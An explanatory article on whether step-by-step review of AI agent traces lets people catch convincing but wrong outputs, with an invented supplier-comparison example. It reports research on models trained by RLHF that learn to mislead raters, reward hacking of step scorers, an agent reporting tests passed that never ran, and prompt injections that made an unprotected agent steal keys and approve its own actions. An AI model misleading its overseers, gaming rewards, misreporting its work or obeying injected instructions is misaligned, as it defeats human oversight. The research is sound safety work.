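# Whether step-by-step checking of AI agent reasoning lets people catch persuasive but incorrect outputs

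## What step-by-step checking is and why it might work

In step-by-step checking, a person inspects the stages of an AI system's work, as well as the finished result, before accepting it. It is mainly used with AI agents. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and completes it through a series of actions, with a language model determining which actions, in what order and how many. One example in the paper is a financial analyst agent that queries a database, fetches market data, runs a calculation and emails the result. Such sequences run from a handful of steps to thousands. Later steps use the output of earlier ones, so a wrong figure near the start can end up in the email.

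The person supervising an agent mostly sees a trace, the interface's record of the agent's plan, reasoning, actions and evidence. According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), current traces contain planned steps, descriptions of each action and the reason for it, summaries, citations and browser screenshots. Products differ considerably in how much they show. Of the 30 prominent agents that Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, ten gave detailed action traces with visible reasoning and six gave only summarised reasoning.

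The reasoning part of a trace usually comes from the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) showed that large models would produce this text when the prompt included a few worked examples. Developers now train models to write it at length. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues give a technical reason to think the text matters. In the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading systems, a long enough chain of serial reasoning has to pass through the written text at some point, because the text serves as the model's working memory. They add that other relevant reasoning may never appear there.

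A trace also differs from the message an agent leaves at the end. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the agent's stated plan, execution log and closing report across 5,851 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Reports are meant to be shorter than the log, so that ratio is not a fault in itself. But in one hand-checked case, the agent reported that all tests had passed when the log contained no test run, which a developer reading only the report could not have noticed.

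A stepwise protocol is any procedure that divides an agent's work into steps and lets a person inspect, approve, question or change them. Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, lets a user edit the plan before the agent acts, take over the browser midway, and approve consequential actions such as a payment. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) distinguishes two ways developers check coding agents: real-time monitoring, where they read action logs or reasoning and may stop the agent, and review after the run.

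Regulators rely on the same idea. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to interpret, override and reverse their outputs, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. But these powers all depend on the user noticing the error. If an agent has picked museum tickets for the wrong day, an example from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the user must notice the date before they can override the choice.

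### Judging the result and judging the process

The idea can be traced to *Factored Cognition*, a project that the non-profit research group Ought was presenting by 2018. Factored cognition means breaking a hard piece of thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought introduced it with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes and can delegate to 100 more. The researcher Paul Christiano had called this kind of process "amplification". The question was how much difficult thinking a tree of short tasks could reproduce.

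This approach was attractive for safety because people could supervise the reasoning itself. In a May 2018 talk, Ought argued that any bad outcome from a system built this way would have to result from a sequence of reasoning steps that humans had endorsed. The speaker called this "far from a guarantee" of good behaviour, but a better starting point than a system known only by its inputs and outputs. Ought later ran an experiment in which people judged arguments one step at a time (Ought, 2020).

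Ought (2022) then gave the position its slogan, "supervise process, not outcomes". People can trust a piece of work because similar work has turned out well before, or because they understand why each part of it is right. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly for the second reason. There were no earlier James Webb telescopes to judge by, but the deployment followed a well-understood plan and used well-understood modules. Similarly, someone deciding whether to take iron supplements can't wait for the outcome, so they look for relevant trials, discard the badly designed ones and combine the rest.

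Ought had two reasons for preferring process over outcomes. First, for many important tasks, such as long-range forecasts or policy decisions, the outcome arrives too late or never. Second, even when outcomes are available, a system optimised hard enough against a measure of them will eventually produce things that seem good but aren't. Both problems are part of the wider problem of scalable oversight, which Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

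Machine-learning researchers turned the contrast into two training methods. Outcome supervision gives a model feedback on its final result, and process supervision gives feedback on each step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) and found similar rates of wrong final answers on grade-school problems. But among problems where the final answer was right, a model trained by reinforcement on final answers alone still had a faulty step in 12.4% of cases, compared with 3.8% for their best process-based method. Both figures are rough because the raters sometimes disagreed. Checking only the final answer can't detect faulty reasoning that leads to a right answer.

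*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) tested step-by-step checking on harder, competition-level mathematics. OpenAI had people label about 800,000 solution steps as correct, incorrect or neutral, and the team trained a scoring model on those labels. Out of many candidate solutions to each test problem, the one this model scored highest was correct 78% of the time, well above the result for a scoring model trained on final answers.

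These results concern training, and they don't show that people can check an agent by reading its steps. The annotators for Uesato and colleagues had the correct solution in front of them, which someone supervising an agent lacks. Steps are also unusually easy to check in mathematics, where errors are relatively unambiguous, and *FindTheFlaws* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the method carries over to medicine, law or biology. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), most reinforcement learning for reasoning tasks still rewards only the final result, not the steps. The steps a person reads today therefore mostly come from models trained that way.

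### An invented example

Suppose a company in Ireland wants to buy 2,000 pumps and asks an agent to compare three suppliers. The company, the prices and the exchange rates here are all invented. The agent's trace has five steps:

1. Read the three quotes and record each unit price and currency.
2. Confirm that every pump meets the specification, and multiply each unit price by 2,000.
3. Convert to euros: Supplier B, $104,000 = €88,400.
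4. Add freight and import duty to each total.
5. Rank the totals and recommend the cheapest.

Nothing in the list looks odd, but in step three the agent took its exchange rate from a company spreadsheet that nobody had updated for over a year. The spreadsheet put a dollar at €0.85, while the actual rate on the day of the comparison was €0.92.

| Supplier | Quote for 2,000 pumps | Freight and duty | Agent's total | Total at the current rate |
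|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €96,000 | €1,500 | €97,500 | €97,500 |
| B | $104,000 | €4,000 | €92,400 | €99,680 |
| C | €99,000 | €1,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 |

The agent closes with a summary: "All three suppliers meet the specification. Including freight and duty, Supplier B is the cheapest at €92,400, a saving of €5,100 on the next-best offer." The summary is clear and specific, and it includes the costs a careful buyer would ask about. But Supplier A is actually the cheapest, so a buyer who follows the advice pays €2,180 too much.

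This is a persuasive error, meaning a wrong output presented so that a typical reviewer is inclined to accept it. Such errors don't have to be intentional. An outdated spreadsheet caused this one, and training can also push models towards them.

Real agents make choices with the same structure. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) give the examples of an agent that changes the criterion for evaluating a result, or drops incomplete records from an analysis and so changes which population it describes. To test automated monitors, they also built 500 small software changes that broke documented behaviour while the existing tests still passed. Those changes were made deliberately, so they don't show how often agents do this unprompted. They do show that a standard check on results can pass when the underlying behaviour is wrong.

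### What a pass is worth

Judging a check takes at least two numbers. The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags. Both are needed because a reviewer could detect every fault by rejecting everything, or avoid all false alarms by accepting everything. For that reason, *ReplayRCA* (2026), which tests AI supervisors that watch an agent live, warns the supervisor that interrupting a run that would have succeeded and letting a mistake through both count against it.

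Both rates can also apply to single steps, in which case the length of the trace matters. If a reviewer wrongly flags only 1% of sound steps, independently each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 5% over the five steps of the pump comparison and about 45% over 59 steps, the median number of actions in the coding sessions above.

Localising an error means identifying the step where it occurs, which goes further than detecting that there is one. A buyer who feels that €92,400 is suspiciously low has detected the error, while one who points to step three has localised it and knows what to fix. Steps four and five also contain wrong figures, but only because they carry over the error from step three. Uesato and colleagues dealt with this by asking annotators for the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that someone would have to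 undo to reach the right solution. Lightman and colleagues observe that when there is no easy way to check the final answer, judging a solution comes down to finding that first mistake.

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 outputs, of which 20% are wrong. They wrongly reject 10% of the correct outputs, and they catch 70% of ordinary errors but only 20% of persuasive ones. How likely a passed output is to be correct depends heavily on the detection rate.

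| | If the errors are ordinary | If the errors are persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 140 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Good outputs rejected | 80 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| Outputs passed | 780 | 880 |
| Wrong outputs among those passed | 60 (7.7%) | 160 (18.2%) |

Review cuts the share of wrong outputs from 20% to about 7.7% when the errors are ordinary, but only to about 18% when they are persuasive. Reviewers do the same amount of work in both cases, but when the errors are persuasive, the buyer learns almost nothing from a pass.

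In general, if *w* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

share of passed outputs that are wrong = *w*(1 − *d*) / [*w*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*)].

When *d* equals *f*, the formula gives *w*, because reviewers who flag good and bad work equally often don't change the proportion of each. If *d* is less than *f*, the passed outputs are worse than the unreviewed ones. Rejections are also less reliable when outputs are persuasive. In the ordinary case, 140 of the 220 rejected outputs, or 64%, are wrong. In the persuasive case, 40 of 120 are wrong, so two-thirds of the rejected outputs were fine.

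The detection rate, *d*, depends on the reviewer and the mix of errors, so a rate measured on obvious mistakes may be a poor guide to the rate on subtle ones. Step-by-step checking is meant to keep *d* high when the errors are persuasive. The idea is that a reviewer should be able to see a stale exchange rate in the line where the conversion happens, even if a polished summary hides it.

### The argument in four premises

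Put as an argument, the case for stepwise checking needs four things to be true:

1. The fault is visible in the steps shown.
2. People can recognise a faulty step.
3. If every step is sound, so is the conclusion.
4. People do look, and they change their verdict according to what they find.

If all four conditions hold, a wrong conclusion means there is at least one unsound step, that step appears in the trace, and the reviewer who reads it sees that it is unsound and rejects the output, even if the summary is well written.

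The pump comparison shows what happens when one of them fails. If step three had said only "convert all prices to euros", even a careful reader could not have found the old exchange rate in the trace. A reader would also have been unable to find it if the trace had shown one calculation while the agent's answer came from another. Visibility therefore depends on the trace's faithfulness, the term researchers use for how closely a trace reflects what produced the output.

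Recognition depends on the reader's knowledge. The trace contains the evidence of the error, $104,000 = €88,400, but the buyer has to divide the second figure by the first, get 0.85, and know that the current rate is 0.92. A buyer who is an expert on pumps but knows nothing about currencies will see a sum that looks correct. Reviewers also have to recognize when a step is right, since one who doubts every conversion will raise too many false alarms.

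The premise about soundness is needed because people check the steps but want to know whether the conclusion is right. Approving every step justifies approving the conclusion only if the steps together are enough to establish it. Even if the agent had used the right rate, recommended Supplier A and got every step correct, the recommendation would still be bad if Supplier A's quote had expired the week before and no step dealt with expiry dates.

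Finally, the buyer may read the recommendation and skip the steps. Or they may notice the odd rate but accept the result anyway because the agent seems to have been thorough. Accepting an AI's output when it is wrong is called overreliance, and it can happen even when the trace contains evidence of the error.

A rough calculation shows how reliably each premise must hold for the argument to work. Each has some chance of holding for a given wrong output, provided the premises it depends on hold. Leaving aside rejections for reasons outside the trace, reviewers catch the output only if all four premises hold. If each chance is 90%, they catch 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, of wrong outputs, slightly less than the 70% in the ordinary case above. If each chance is two in three, they catch about 20%, the rate at which a pass was almost no evidence that an output was correct. The rate is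 also 20% if one premise holds a fifth of the time and the other three always hold.

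## How an AI output comes to be convincing and wrong

A persuasive error is an output that is wrong but that a typical reviewer, with the usual time, knowledge and tools, is more likely than not to accept. It must be wrong by a standard that doesn't depend on the reviewer, such as the day's exchange rate or a full set of software tests. Whether an error is persuasive depends on the setting, since an accountant with an afternoon to check may catch an error that a buyer with three minutes would accept.

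Several other terms overlap with this one. An obvious mistake is an error that the typical reviewer catches. A hallucination is a detail the model made up. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) defines sycophancy, or flattery, as the tendency to agree with users over giving truthful answers. Deliberate deception requires an intent, usually held by a person behind the system, to make the reader believe something false.

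Persuasiveness is about the reader's reaction, fabrication about the content, flattery about the user's wishes and deception about somebody's purpose, so they can come apart. Here are five faulty outputs from the invented pump comparison:

| Faulty output | Would the buyer accept it? | Invented fact? | Flattery? | Meant to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An old exchange rate makes Supplier B look cheapest | Yes | No | No | No |
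| An extra zero puts Supplier A's total at €975,000 | No | No | No | No |
| The agent makes up a delivery date for Supplier C: 31 June | No | Yes | No | No |
| The buyer hopes Supplier C will win, and the agent ranks C first although its own table shows C as the dearest | No | No | Yes | No |
| A salesman hides an instruction in Supplier B's quote, and the agent calls B cheapest beside a table that shows A is cheaper | No | No | No | Yes |

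An incorrect output can be persuasive without made-up facts, flattery or bad intent, and an output with any of these may convince no one. They can also contribute to persuasion, as when a made-up statistic convinces the reader.

### How training on approval can reward persuasion

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a sample of outputs, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

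A rating records what the rater believes about an output, so a wrong answer that convinces the rater gets as high a rating as a right one. Training on these ratings then leads the model to produce more such answers, even if nobody intends it.

In the previous section's symbols (*w* for the share of wrong outputs, *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false alarm rate),

share of outputs approved = (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*) + *w*(1 − *d*).

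Suppose half of an AI's outputs are wrong, and raters reject 60% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. They then approve 60% of all outputs. Training can raise approval to 70% by halving the share of wrong outputs to 25%. It can also raise approval to 70% with no gain in correctness, if the wrong outputs become harder to spot and raters catch only 40% of them. The reward is the same in both cases, but about 14% of approved outputs are wrong in the first case and about 43% in the second.

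The incentive to be right also weakens as *d* falls. Correcting a wrong output raises its chance of approval by *d* − *f*, which drops from 40 percentage points to 20 in the example. If raters catch wrong outputs no more often than they reject right ones, correcting an output doesn't raise its chance of approval at all.

Training can make a model's responses more accurate or merely more convincing, depending on which is easier for the model to improve. Hurried raters make it easier to be convincing, because people tend to approve flawed responses that are assertive, long or in agreement with them. *Hofstadter-Mobius Loops* cites an analysis of human preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs. Training against models of those preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement with the user. In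 April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

### What happened to human raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) were the first to systematically measure this effect on people, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They collected 150 hours of human judgments on outputs from two small models before and after RLHF, without telling the judges which version had produced each output.

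One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The other task used programming problems from the APPS dataset. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Participants in both tasks earned more money for correct judgments.

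For QuALITY questions, the researchers trained one reward model on people's judgments of answers to such questions and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare responses. For programming, they had too few ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward after a pilot showed that raters mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

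| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. False positives rose 24 points on QuALITY, where the detection rate fell from 59% to 35%, and 18 points on APPS, the programming setting, where it fell from 70% to 52%. Wen and colleagues calculated these figures on problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which problems the model failed can't explain the drop. Reduced effort can't explain it either, because readers used their full three minutes with both versions and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

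After RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable. Before, an argument might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. One reader approved a wrong answer because its "statement and statistics" supported it, but the model had fabricated the statistics. Wrong programs contained fewer of the slips that raters look for first, and they could pass every test a rater wrote. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which led raters to rely more on those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed the rater's tests and the original model's program failed them, although the trained model's program passed only 27% of the full test set and the original's passed 58%.

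Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of misbehaviour. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model. Tools that catch deliberately trained deception may therefore miss persuasive errors that arise unintentionally.

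A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how ordinary the training was. They examined the code and found that the reward models for QuALITY never received the story. The model in training received only a short opening excerpt, which in about 86–88% of examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so training could hardly make it more accurate. Without the story, the reward models couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so they could only reward how good an argument sounded.

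Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward model, using full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step prompting. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell disappeared. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, the pattern didn't return, even though accuracy stayed close to chance. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, which looks fragile.

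*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argue that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs. They also say that withholding the story from the reward model was meant to imitate real supervision, in which people with little time can't check a long source for every answer.

The critics didn't repeat the human study, so its main finding, that people accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models, still stands. But the critique weakens the claim that well-run RLHF normally has an effect this large. The programming result is more secure, because cut-off text affected roughly a third of the prompts there, and the critics themselves would be surprised if such flaws accounted for most of the effect. The critique also applies to agents to some extent, since a reviewer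 who rates an agent's report without opening the files behind it is in much the same position as a reward model that scores answers without seeing the story.

### Explanations that argue for a wrong answer

Researchers can also produce persuasive errors by asking a model to argue for something false. This lets them separate the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict.

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) gathered 11,780 ratings of news headlines from 589 participants. Each participant rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from an AI system, some of it deliberately wrong, and could then revise the rating. Some participants got only a label, "true" or "false", while others also got an explanation written by GPT-3.

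A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by about 1.7. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.3 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.7. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, although the researchers had not preregistered that comparison. This may be partly because someone who already doubts a false headline has little room to lower their rating when an honest explanation agrees with them.

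The logic of an explanation had some effect on belief. Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee the truth of the label. Readers believed false headlines about 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid. For true headlines that the AI called false, the researchers found no significant difference. This gives some support to step-by-step checking, because readers seem to react when a conclusion doesn't follow. But a valid argument can start from a false premise, as when the pump agent calculated correctly from a stale exchange rate.

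A live conversation gives a persuader more ways to persuade. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-question quiz experiment with 1,242 people. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with either a human persuader or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Accurate quiz takers and successful human persuaders could win bonuses.

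| Quiz takers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% |
| Human arguing for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Human arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

Claude was better than paid humans at persuading quiz takers to choose both correct and incorrect answers. Its messages were more than twice as long as the human ones and used harder words, and Liu and colleagues suggest that its greater show of conviction may explain the result. Quiz takers could not tell from the confident tone whether the advice was correct.

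Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people learning that the AI was unreliable. The quiz made that fairly easy, since about half the advice favored wrong answers and participants knew it might not help them. Someone reviewing an agent that is usually right would see far fewer signs that it can be wrong. The experiment also used a 2024 model instructed to persuade, so it shows what such a model could do under those instructions, not how often agents mislead people in ordinary work.

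### Rewarding the steps instead

If rewarding convincing results produces convincing mistakes, one remedy is process supervision, which rewards the reasoning steps. As the previous section described, Uesato and colleagues found far fewer faulty steps behind right answers when they trained this way. Oddly, they also found that a reward model trained only on final answers agreed more closely with human judgments of the steps than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. When they trained against that model, 5.5% of right answers had faulty reasoning behind them, less than half the rate for training directly on final answers. On school arithmetic, learning to predict right answers seems to involve learning to recognise sound steps, though Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to their dataset.

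To make the most of their labellers' time, Lightman and colleagues showed them "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which their current scoring model rated highly despite a wrong final answer. In a smaller simulation, selecting solutions this way made the labelled data about 2.6 times as efficient. The finished scoring model's lead over one trained on final answers grew with the number of candidate solutions.

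But Lightman and colleagues used the scoring model only to choose among existing solutions. The main objection applies to training the solution-writing model against the scorer, which they didn't do. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a step scorer rewards plausible-looking steps rather than valid ones, the model in training "may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable". The approval formula applies to a single step just as it does to a whole answer, so training can produce more of the errors that the scorer misses.

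In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, using scores from a step-scoring model as the only reward. The model wrote elaborate but flawed solutions, and with a scorer called Skywork, its average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 while its accuracy never exceeded about 4%.

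With a scorer from the Qwen family, the score reached the maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model's entire response had become "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mathematical claim, so the scorer had no mistake to find.

Tiwari and colleagues then measured how much of the Skywork gain came from style. On new problems, the average score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it. When they reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the score dropped to 0.472, so 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on wording. This was a severe test because the model could solve almost none of these problems before training. As with the cut-off stories, it had little chance of raising its score by being more correct, but it could still write in ways the scorer rated more highly.

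Other developers have seen milder versions of this problem. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models split simple operations into needless sub-steps, which raised the share of steps that counted as correct. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports the same padding in several studies, with no gain in accuracy. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that earned reward when its critiques resembled human ones. Late in training, it began repeating identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. Padding also gives human reviewers more lines to read without adding any that matter.

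Defenders of process supervision can answer that rewarding results alone has a similar problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that final-answer rewards teach models to guess an answer and then verify it, because the reward is the same whether the model derived the answer or searched for it. The paper proposes penalising the process as well as the outcome. Tiwari and colleagues also recommend combining the two checks. For code, the survey lists Posterior-GRPO, in which the reward for good reasoning depends on how the program performs when it runs, so steps that sound good get no reward on their own.

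This answer works where a reliable check on the result exists. But Ought based its case for supervising the process largely on tasks that lack such a check. On those tasks, supervision has to rely on judging the steps alone, so the objection still applies in full.

It also matters who is judging. The scorers that failed were automated, and any person would reject a solution consisting of one cheerful sentence. Wen and colleagues likewise consider fooling a reward model less harmful than fooling people, because people can still reject an output that fooled only the model. The elaborate, flawed solutions are more worrying because they at least look like mathematics, but none of these experiments on step rewards measured whether human readers would accept the resulting steps.

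### Training models to be checkable

A different approach puts persuasive errors into the training itself. In a prover-verifier game, one model (the prover) writes solutions and a weaker model (the verifier) learns to judge them. Some of the prover's training consists of arguing for wrong answers as convincingly as it can, so the verifier gets practice at resisting them. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, define the goal, checkability, by two properties:

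- *Completeness*: whenever the prover's answer is right, the verifier accepts its solution.
- *Soundness*: the verifier rejects every solution that has a wrong answer, however it is written.

Soundness amounts to saying that, for this verifier, persuasive errors don't exist.

Kirchner and colleagues applied the method to grade-school mathematics in 2024 and found that it lowered accuracy. Kim and Lee report that the checkable model got 60% of problems right, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. The field calls this loss the legibility tax.

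Kim and Lee try to avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from training one model to be both correct and easy to check. They divide the work between two models. The solver is trained only to get answers right. The translator rewrites the solver's solution in a form that the verifier can check, and must keep the same answer. A "sneaky" version of the translator is given the correct answer and argues for a different one. In their experiment, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a single model trained for both goals scored 22.3%.

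Kim and Lee prove that checkability holds when the game reaches equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy. Real training only approximates that point. The proof also concerns the trained verifier, and they did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. And because the translator only has to preserve the solver's answer, the tidy steps it writes may not be the ones that led to that answer.

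## How step-by-step oversight protocols are designed

The designer of a stepwise protocol decides how large each step is, what people see of it, when they check it, what they can do about a problem, and who chooses which steps to inspect. These choices largely determine whether a fault is visible and whether anyone looks at it, which are two of the four premises behind stepwise checking.

### What counts as a step, and what people see of it

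A step can be as small as a sentence. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) split a model's chain of thought into sentences, and a single trace could run to more than 100 steps. Of the 2,030 sentences in 13 traces that the team studied closely, only 1,171 made a claim that could be right or wrong. The rest were remarks such as "Let us consider this approach", which contain nothing to check.

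A step can also be a whole stage of the work. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose plans had a median of two steps on three sets of test tasks. One step might be to find the latest papers on a topic, and the next to put them in a spreadsheet. Each can involve dozens of searches, clicks and page loads.

Splitting the reasoning into smaller steps makes each one easier to judge, but gives the checker more to read and more chances to raise a false alarm. Larger steps are quicker to read but can hide a fault completely. In the pump comparison, for example, the single step "convert all prices to euros" would hide the old exchange rate.

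Agents also keep different kinds of records. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, tried nine agent products and found three common displays. Some list each step as a clickable item that opens a screenshot. Others put the agent's activity or reasoning inside the screenshots, with a slider for moving through them. A few play back the screenshots with no written log.

Showing people both a text log and screenshots helps because the two can disagree. When eight people used three of these agents, the most common error was a mismatch between the action in the log and the one on the screen. In a travel booking, for example, the log recorded a click on 4 July but the screenshot showed 9 July selected, so someone who read only the log would have missed the error.

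People checking a model's reasoning can often see only a summary of it. According to Chen and colleagues, in March 2026 the chat interfaces of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed summaries of the model's reasoning, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the raw text. A summary is easier to read, but the provider decides what it includes, and it may omit a faulty step.

A display can also be organised around the result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three alternatives to the usual log:

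- a flowchart, with the agent's main actions as boxes;
- a written answer with underlined phrases that open the supporting screenshots;
- a "specification", which lists the requirements the answer has to meet and the assumptions the agent made.

A specification for the pump comparison might include "assumes €0.85 to the dollar, from the company spreadsheet" and "assumes all three quotes are still valid". The first would show the buyer the fault. The second would raise a question that none of the agent's five steps dealt with. But an assumption can be listed only if someone or something notices that the agent made it. In their first test of these designs, the researchers wrote the summaries by hand.

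### When people look and what they can do

Checking a plan before work starts can catch a misunderstanding about the goal before any work has to be redone, but it can't catch mistakes the agent hasn't made yet. Checking at the end covers everything, but by then the agent may have built 30 steps on an early error or sent an email that nobody can take back. Checking during the work avoids both problems, though it requires someone to be available while the agent is running.

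Most of the products that Zhou and colleagues examined ran from start to finish and left the checking to the end. Some paused, but only when they couldn't continue, such as when they needed a password, and never to have the user check the work so far. One of the agents let people take control at any time, but six of the eight participants said this left them unsure when to check. They would have had to watch constantly to catch an error as it happened, which would leave little reason to use an agent.

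How people can respond to a fault matters as much as when they see it. The simplest control lets them approve or reject an action. Rejecting stops a bad action but doesn't tell the agent what was wrong, and several people who tried Magentic-UI wanted to be able to propose an alternative. Some also wanted to go back to the faulty step, change it and rerun the task from there. The pump buyer could then correct the rate in step three and keep the work from steps one and two.

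The user or the agent can pick which steps to inspect, though the user may not know where to look and the agent may not detect its own mistakes. Developers can also write fixed rules, use a separate program to look for signs of error, or calculate a schedule in advance.

### Magentic-UI from plan to final answer

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, combines several of these methods. A language model called the Orchestrator makes the plan and assigns the work to specialised agents, which browse the web, write and run code, or handle files. The software treats the user as another team member, so the Orchestrator can assign steps to them too.

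During joint planning, the Orchestrator first asks the user a question if the request is unclear. It then writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language, each with a title, details and the name of the agent that will do it. The user can rewrite the steps, ask for changes in a message or request a new plan, and no step runs until they accept the plan.

Mozannar and colleagues chose to write the plan in plain sentences because users can read and edit them, although a computer program would have allowed branches and parallel steps. A pump buyer who knows about currencies could add "use today's exchange rate" to the plan and prevent the error, but they would have to think of it before seeing any figures. The plan is also incomplete, since the agents often take more actions within a step than its description suggests.

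During joint execution, the Orchestrator records after each round of work whether the current step is complete, whether the plan needs to change and which agent should act next. A changed plan goes back to the user for approval. Meanwhile, the user can watch the browser, pause the agent, take over the browser and hand control back. When a step is finished, the interface collapses its actions under a heading to keep the screen readable.

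The agent can also interrupt the user, but it is instructed to try everything else first. It asks for help when it is stuck or when the task turns out to be ambiguous. The old exchange rate causes neither problem. The spreadsheet opens and the multiplication works, so the agent moves on. A rule based on the agent's own difficulties will therefore tend to miss persuasive errors.

**Approval of irreversible actions.** Before an agent acts, a component called the action guard looks up a label that the developers have given to that type of action:

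| Label | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | The user must approve or reject it |
| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | A language model decides whether to ask the user |
| Never irreversible | Scrolling a page | The action goes ahead |

Users also set a list of permitted websites, and the agent must ask before it visits any other.

The team tested these protections with 24 attacks, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. None succeeded under the default settings. The agents also ran in isolated containers without the user's passwords, so approval wasn't the only defence. When the researchers switched the protections off, the agent followed hidden instructions to steal private keys, and to log in to its own interface and approve its own actions.

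The guard is meant to prevent harmful actions, not to catch faulty reasoning. Reading an old exchange rate does no damage in itself, so the guard would have no reason to step in. It would interrupt later, when the agent was about to submit the order, and ask the buyer to approve a purchase from Supplier B. The agent would have made the mistake two steps earlier, and the request would concern the order rather than the arithmetic behind it.

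The 12 people who tried the system disagreed about how many approvals they wanted. Half saw no need to approve adding something to a shopping cart. Three found it excessive to have to approve a change of plan they had asked for. Two others preferred more approvals than strictly necessary, in case the agent made an important decision without them.

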